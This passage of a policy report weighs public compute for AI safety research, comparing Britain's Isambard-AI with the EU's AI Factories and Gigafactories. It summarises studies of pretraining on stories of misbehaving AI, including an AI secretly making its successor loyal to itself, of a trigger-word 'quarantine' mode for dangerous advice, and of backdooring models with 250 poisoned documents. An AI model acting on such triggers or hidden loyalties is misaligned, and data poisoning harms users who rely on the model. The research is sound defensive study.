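Language models learn from text that includes a lot of science fiction and commentary about AI turning on people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes the models behave worse. The team, led by a small Cambridge group called Geodesic Research, compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in what their training text contained about AI.

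For one model, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and acts either well or badly. The fourth had ordinary text alone. The team then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to human goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. These are the shares of bad choices:

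| Training text | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The right-hand column is the better test, because the synthetic documents more or less contained the answers to the scenarios on the left. In the right-hand column, good examples still helped, while bad ones made no difference. The benefit lasted after the researchers trained the models further as chat assistants. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained with ordinary text.

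Choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The team also had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours, somewhat more than the rule of thumb predicts, so the largest Open Access award would cover about 70 runs rather than 96. The team reused an existing model as its baseline and trained the other three from scratch, which took around 60,000 GPU-hours. That would take 20 months on four chips, or 11 hours on the whole of Isambard-AI. Training all four models three times each, to account for luck, would take 240,000 GPU-hours, about a sixth of the largest award.

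The researchers thank Bristol for access to Isambard-AI, but they also thank a company, Cambridge Inference, so the public machine may have supplied only part of the computing. Renting 60,000 hours would cost about $180,000, which a charitable foundation could have paid but few university groups could. Without public compute, the experiment would probably have come later or used smaller models.

### Keeping a bad habit in quarantine

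Several of the same researchers then ran an experiment that needed much larger models. Developers sometimes have to train on data that teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare a model to keep the skill but not the habit. They invented a word for a special "quarantine" mode and trained the model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in that mode. Next they trained it to give dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the invented word in its instructions. Finally they removed the word and checked whether the model still behaved badly.

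A 120-billion-parameter model trained on the documents gave dangerous advice in 21% of answers, compared with 49% for a model given the same instructions but not trained on the documents. It misbehaved 17% of the time on a range of other tests, compared with 41% for the other model. It also kept harmless behaviours from the same data, such as answering in German.

The method has serious weaknesses. A simpler technique, in which the training instructions explicitly tell the model to give bad advice, worked better against dangerous advice and about as well on the other tests. The new method did not work on a 30-billion-parameter model and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Telling the 120-billion-parameter model in ordinary English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of dangerous advice back to 51%.

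Memory was a bigger obstacle here than computing time. Training all of a model's parameters usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so the 120-billion-parameter model needs about 1.9 terabytes, as much as 20 Isambard-AI chips have. A group restricted to the smallest model would have seen only the failure. The paper says the research would not have been possible without the access to Isambard-AI that AISI provided. A company could certainly have run the experiment, but of the three safety studies here, this one most plausibly owes its existence to public compute.

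### Poisoning a model with 250 documents

The best-known AISI project relied much less on Isambard-AI. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied how many malicious documents an attacker must add to a model's training data to plant a hidden trigger, in this case a phrase that makes the model produce gibberish. AISI worked on the study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionately more text.

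Poisoning worked with 250 documents at every model size tested, but not with 100. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text, and an attacker could plausibly get that many web pages into a training set. The researchers did not test whether the trigger would survive the safety training that companies give their models before release, so the danger to finished products is less certain.

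The 72 runs would take about 175,000 GPU-hours by the rule of thumb. The paper acknowledges Isambard-AI but doesn't specify what ran on it. An Anthropic researcher carried out the large training runs with advice from two colleagues at the company, and Anthropic could easily have supplied the chips. Some follow-up experiments used Baskerville, an older publicly funded machine in Birmingham. The study would probably have happened without Isambard-AI, and AISI's staff may have mattered more to it than AISI's computing time.

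### A small share of the machine

Even if Isambard-AI had done all the from-scratch training for *Alignment Pretraining* and the poisoning study, it would have used about 235,000 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of its yearly capacity. Safety researchers could therefore do much more work on it without noticeably reducing the time available for medicine or materials research.

Safety groups have difficulty getting access. The Open Access call did not name safety among its six fields, although a project on new algorithms could qualify under AI for scientific discovery. A safety group that needs more than a Gateway award must therefore fit its work to that heading or find a sponsor such as AISI. AISI sponsorship has worked well for Geodesic Research, but it gives one government institute considerable influence over which large safety experiments can run, including any that might question its own methods.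 Reserving 1% of the machine for an open safety competition would provide 477,000 GPU-hours a year, enough for three of the nine-run experiments.

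## The European Union: AI Factories and AI Gigafactories

The EU has spread its money across the continent, while Britain concentrated its money on one large machine. The EU co-funds supercomputers through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body based in Luxembourg. The European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members govern EuroHPC, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). The supercomputers and their support teams form a network of 19 AI Factories. EuroHPC also wants private consortia to build up to seven much larger sites, called AI Gigafactories, and sell some of the computing time to governments.

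*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) caps the EU's contribution to EuroHPC at €4.1 billion and gives the Gigafactories their legal basis. The participating states must at least match the EU's contribution. EuroHPC puts total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories at around €10 billion for 2021–2027.

### Nineteen AI Factories

An AI Factory offers computing time, training, data facilities and technical help. EuroHPC selected six more factories in October 2025, bringing the total to 19 (EuroHPC JU, 2025). There are also 13 Antennas, which connect users in other countries to an existing factory. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories* lists a British Antenna linked to a factory in Stuttgart.

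In January 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) listed ten factories that did not yet have their new systems. EuroHPC plans 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade, which it expects to increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. The largest machine already running is JUPITER in Germany, with the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. A French machine of the same class, Alice Recoque, is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

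### Who gets time, and how much

EuroHPC has three access routes for firms and a separate one for AI researchers. These are the limits in EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025):

| Route | Main users | Size of award | Maximum duration | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Small firms and newcomers | 5,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Small firms used to supercomputers | 10,000–50,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4 working days |
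| Large Scale | Firms with large AI projects | 50,000–2,400,000 GPU-hours | 12 months | 2 weeks after a cut-off date |
| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies and firms in EU-funded projects | 20,000–90,000 node-hours | 6 months | 1 month after a cut-off date |

A start-up can be running on a Playground award within days, whereas NAIRR can take three months to decide on a full request. The largest award to a firm would cover about 164 of the 7-billion-parameter training runs in the earlier example, if the chips were H100s.

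Researchers receive time in node-hours, where a node is one server. The GPU nodes on the main EuroHPC machines have four GPUs each, so the scientific awards come to between 80,000 and 360,000 GPU-hours. The nine-run experiment on training data would need 131,000 GPU-hours on H100s, well within this range, but about 420,000 on the older A100s, too many for a single award. Which machine has free time therefore matters a good deal to a safety researcher. Those who need more can apply for "extreme scale" access, but the review takes six months.

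EuroHPC charges nothing for time awarded through its access calls, and applicants do not have to be in the EU. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs* list Britain, Israel, Ukraine and Tunisia among the countries eligible for time on the machines acquired before 2020.

According to its January 2026 figures, EuroHPC had supported 2,334 projects since 2021 with 145 million node-hours, an average of about 62,000 per project. These totals start well before the first AI Factory, so they include ordinary scientific computing, some of it on nodes without GPUs, and they don't separate firms from researchers. The nearest guide to that split is a rule that the three industrial routes together can use at most 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time (EuroHPC JU, 2025). The AI Factories advertise mainly to start-ups, but most of that share is left for other users.

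Demand for the free computing time is high. The GPU section of LUMI, in Finland, and MareNostrum, in Spain, had stopped taking new allocations because of "exceptionally high demand", according to an undated notice in a copy of EuroHPC's call text on the grants website Granted AI. EuroHPC's own page for researchers also warns that parts of some machines may be full.

### Governments as anchor customers

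EuroHPC buys AI Factory supercomputers together with the host countries, but a private consortium would finance, build and run a Gigafactory. The EU and member states would be anchor customers, promising in advance to buy some of its computing time. Their guaranteed payments should help the consortium borrow and attract investors.

The regulation allowed EuroHPC either to help pay for the computers and own part of them, or to sign a long-term contract for access. EuroHPC had planned to let bidders choose, according to earlier answers from EuroHPC JU, but it had settled on the contract by the time it published the call in July 2026 (EuroHPC JU, *Tender Specifications*, 2026).

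After signing, a consortium has up to 18 months to open its site. Public customers start paying once the site has passed a technical audit, and they continue for five years at prices agreed in advance. Taxpayers therefore pay nothing for a site that never opens, but they carry some of the risk that computing gets cheaper, because they would still owe the agreed price. If prices keep rising, as they did in early 2026, the contracts could save taxpayers money.

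### Why the chip counts differ

A full-size Gigafactory needs at least 75,000 H100-equivalents, or 100,000 for the larger class. The figures of 25,000 and 40,000 chips in press reports are the minimums for the first phase. The consortium must expand to full size only in a second phase, which depends on the EU's next long-term budget. It would have up to 12 months to expand once the money was available.

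The four smaller sites could therefore open at about JUPITER's size. If all seven sites met their minimums, they would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase one and 600,000 after expansion, about a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

These are still powerful machines. The run of 10²⁷ FLOP estimated earlier for OpenAI would take more than three years on JUPITER, and about nine and a half months on a site with 100,000 chips and no other customers. In its presentation, EuroHPC suggests training models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". By the rule of thumb, training a model with 100 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about seven years on the 100,000-chip site. Designs that use only some of their parameters for each token would need less computation, but the suggestion still looks far-fetched.

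### The money

EuroHPC has set these maximum EU contributions:

| | Four medium sites | Three large sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one, per site | €100 million | €200 million | |
| Phase two, per site | €400 million | €800 million | |
| Phase one, all sites | €400 million | €600 million | €1 billion |
| Phase two, all sites | €1.6 billion | €2.4 billion | €4 billion |
| Both phases | €2 billion | €3 billion | €5 billion |

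Participating states must at least match each EU contribution, which brings the public total to €10 billion or more. The EU hopes for another €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Together these make up the €30 billion in the headlines. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion of this. The other €4 billion of its contribution needs approval in the 2028–2034 budget.

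The EU's contribution also cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, so a large site would have to spend €5.9 billion on equipment alone to receive the full €1 billion. EuroHPC estimates the whole cost of a Gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more. Since 17% of €5 billion is €850 million, some sites may receive less than the full amount.

A Gigafactory would be mostly a commercial data centre, and the public would get only a small part of its computing time. At €2.50 per GPU-hour, close to the three dollars assumed earlier, the €2 billion that the EU and the states plan to spend on phase one would buy 800 million GPU-hours over five years. That is about 8% of what the seven sites could deliver at their minimum size, but more than three times Isambard-AI's capacity. EuroHPC expects large discounts, which would raise the share, but the price also has to cover software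 and support.

The Commission defends this model by arguing that governments could not afford the sites alone. Seven sites at €5 billion each would cost €35 billion, more than eight times the EU's ceiling for EuroHPC. If the plan works, each public euro will attract two euros of private investment. That ratio would overstate the effect of public funding if the investors would have built data centres in Europe anyway.

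Buying compute time may also cost the public more in the long run than owning machines. If Isambard-AI's £225 million covers five years of operation, €2 billion would pay for seven or eight such machines, which at full use would provide more than twice as many hours as the contracts. The comparison is rough, since Gigafactory customers would also get managed services and newer chips, but it suggests that EuroHPC should insist on the discounts.

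### A slow start

The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in Gigafactories in 2025. EuroHPC planned to open the formal call in February 2026 but published it on 30 July, with a deadline of 12 November. In October it moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA tras no recibir ofertas* (2026). The lack of bids was little sign of low interest, because three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for large contracts have little reason to submit early.

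In a second delay, on 5 November, EuroHPC moved the deadline for the medium sites to 4 February 2027 and kept 3 December for the large ones. EuroHPC said in its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) that member states needed time to complete their budget procedures and submit financial commitments. The regulation had required those commitments before the call opened, though EuroHPC had planned to accept provisional ones from states without an approved budget. Consortia can't easily persuade banks to lend against a government contract until the government has secured its half of the money.

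EuroHPC also told bidders in both classes to resubmit everything through new links. There is no news yet of how many consortia bid for the large sites by 3 December.

Several groups have announced or begun preparing bids. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton formed a Nordic-Baltic consortium in November (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026). Spain's group includes Telefónica, the bank Santander and the Catalan government. In September, *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (Economía Digital, 2026) described it as far from meeting the EU's deadlines. Portugal has offered up to €200 million for computing time at a site in Sines, a port with undersea cables and plenty of power. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were interested but worried about bureaucracy (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has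 Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026).

### Will enough customers pay?

The queues for LUMI and MareNostrum show that European researchers and start-ups want more computing time. But those users pay nothing, so the queues are weaker evidence of demand for the Gigafactories. On the estimate above, a Gigafactory consortium would have to sell about nine-tenths of its capacity at commercial prices, in competition with Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

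*The European Union's AI Factories*, by the think tank interface, warns that weak links with the private sector may limit what the AI Factories achieve, and that smaller, less technologically advanced regions may struggle to attract firms to their machines. It recommends placing Gigafactories where there is already a promising AI industry. Under EuroHPC's matching rule, however, a site also needs a government willing to pay. A country with a large budget and few AI firms could therefore win a site that a better-placed but poorer country could not afford.

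A consortium can reduce the risk by signing up a large cloud company as another anchor customer. That would fill the machines quickly, but the company might well be American.

### How European would they be?

EuroHPC has written strict rules for the core of each site. An EU-controlled organisation must lead the consortium, and the operator must be based in a member state. Staff in the EU must run the critical systems, and operational data must stay in the EU, beyond the reach of foreign courts and security agencies. A public body made up of the Commission and the funding states must approve any change of ownership that affects their interests. By the fourth year after opening, each site should also have a European-controlled software system.

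Other anchor customers are exempt from much of this. A global cloud company that rents part of a Gigafactory can run that part itself and sell services from it without meeting the sovereignty and data rules. Only user screening applies to the whole site. EuroHPC argues that such customers can make a site viable in its early years, and it requires bidders to plan for a broader European customer base later. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), from the European digital policy group Open Future, criticises both the sovereignty claim and the use of "public money as guaranteed demand".

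The exemption matters less for researchers than for the EU's industrial ambitions. A researcher using publicly purchased time would be on the European-run part of the site, and a foreign cloud company could not simply switch it off. But a European bank that rented computing from an American company inside a Gigafactory would hardly be more independent than it is now.

Both parts depend on American chips. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European processors in phase two, when the bidders judge the processors good enough, but does not require it. Under an American export ban, the installed chips would keep running, but the ban would block expansion and replacements.

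### Room for safety research

The regulation requires EuroHPC to reserve some Gigafactory time for EU-funded research and innovation, with priority in the queue. "Innovation" includes developing products. The regulation does not set a percentage for the reserved time, and it does not reserve any time for safety.

For the first contracts, EuroHPC has divided the purchased computing time by type of service. At medium sites, half will go to ready-made models and applications, aimed mainly at public administrations and small firms, and half to development platforms and direct use of the hardware. At large sites, the shares are 40% and 60% respectively. Safety researchers who want to train models or alter their internal activity need the development platforms or direct use of the hardware. The ready-made services include safety filters and tools for checking compliance with EU law, which may help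 a public office use AI responsibly but are of little use for studying why a model misbehaves.

The Gigafactories could also help safety researchers by producing better open models. EuroHPC may give free time to European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models", chosen in an EU-wide competition. At the price assumed earlier, the EU and its partner states could buy about 33 days a year on all 40,000 chips at one large phase-one site. That would support a training run of 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of the OpenAI-sized run. The model would probably trail the frontier, but outsiders could study it closely. It would be much more useful to them if EuroHPC required the winners to publish their training data.

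Researchers can already apply for time on the existing machines. EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) mentions "ethical" AI but not safety. It is open to all types of scientific users whose research relies on AI models, so a safety group can apply without presenting its work as biology or materials science. In that respect it is less restrictive than Britain's 2026 Open Access call. EuroHPC's usage totals don't show how many of the 2,334 projects concerned safety.

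The EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most capable models, might use a Gigafactory to test them. The regulation gives public bodies free access to the EU's share and allows special rules for strategic and security projects. It does not name the Office or promise it priority, whereas the British government promised priority to its own institute. Separately, the EU's AI Act allows the Office to demand access to a company's model to evaluate it.
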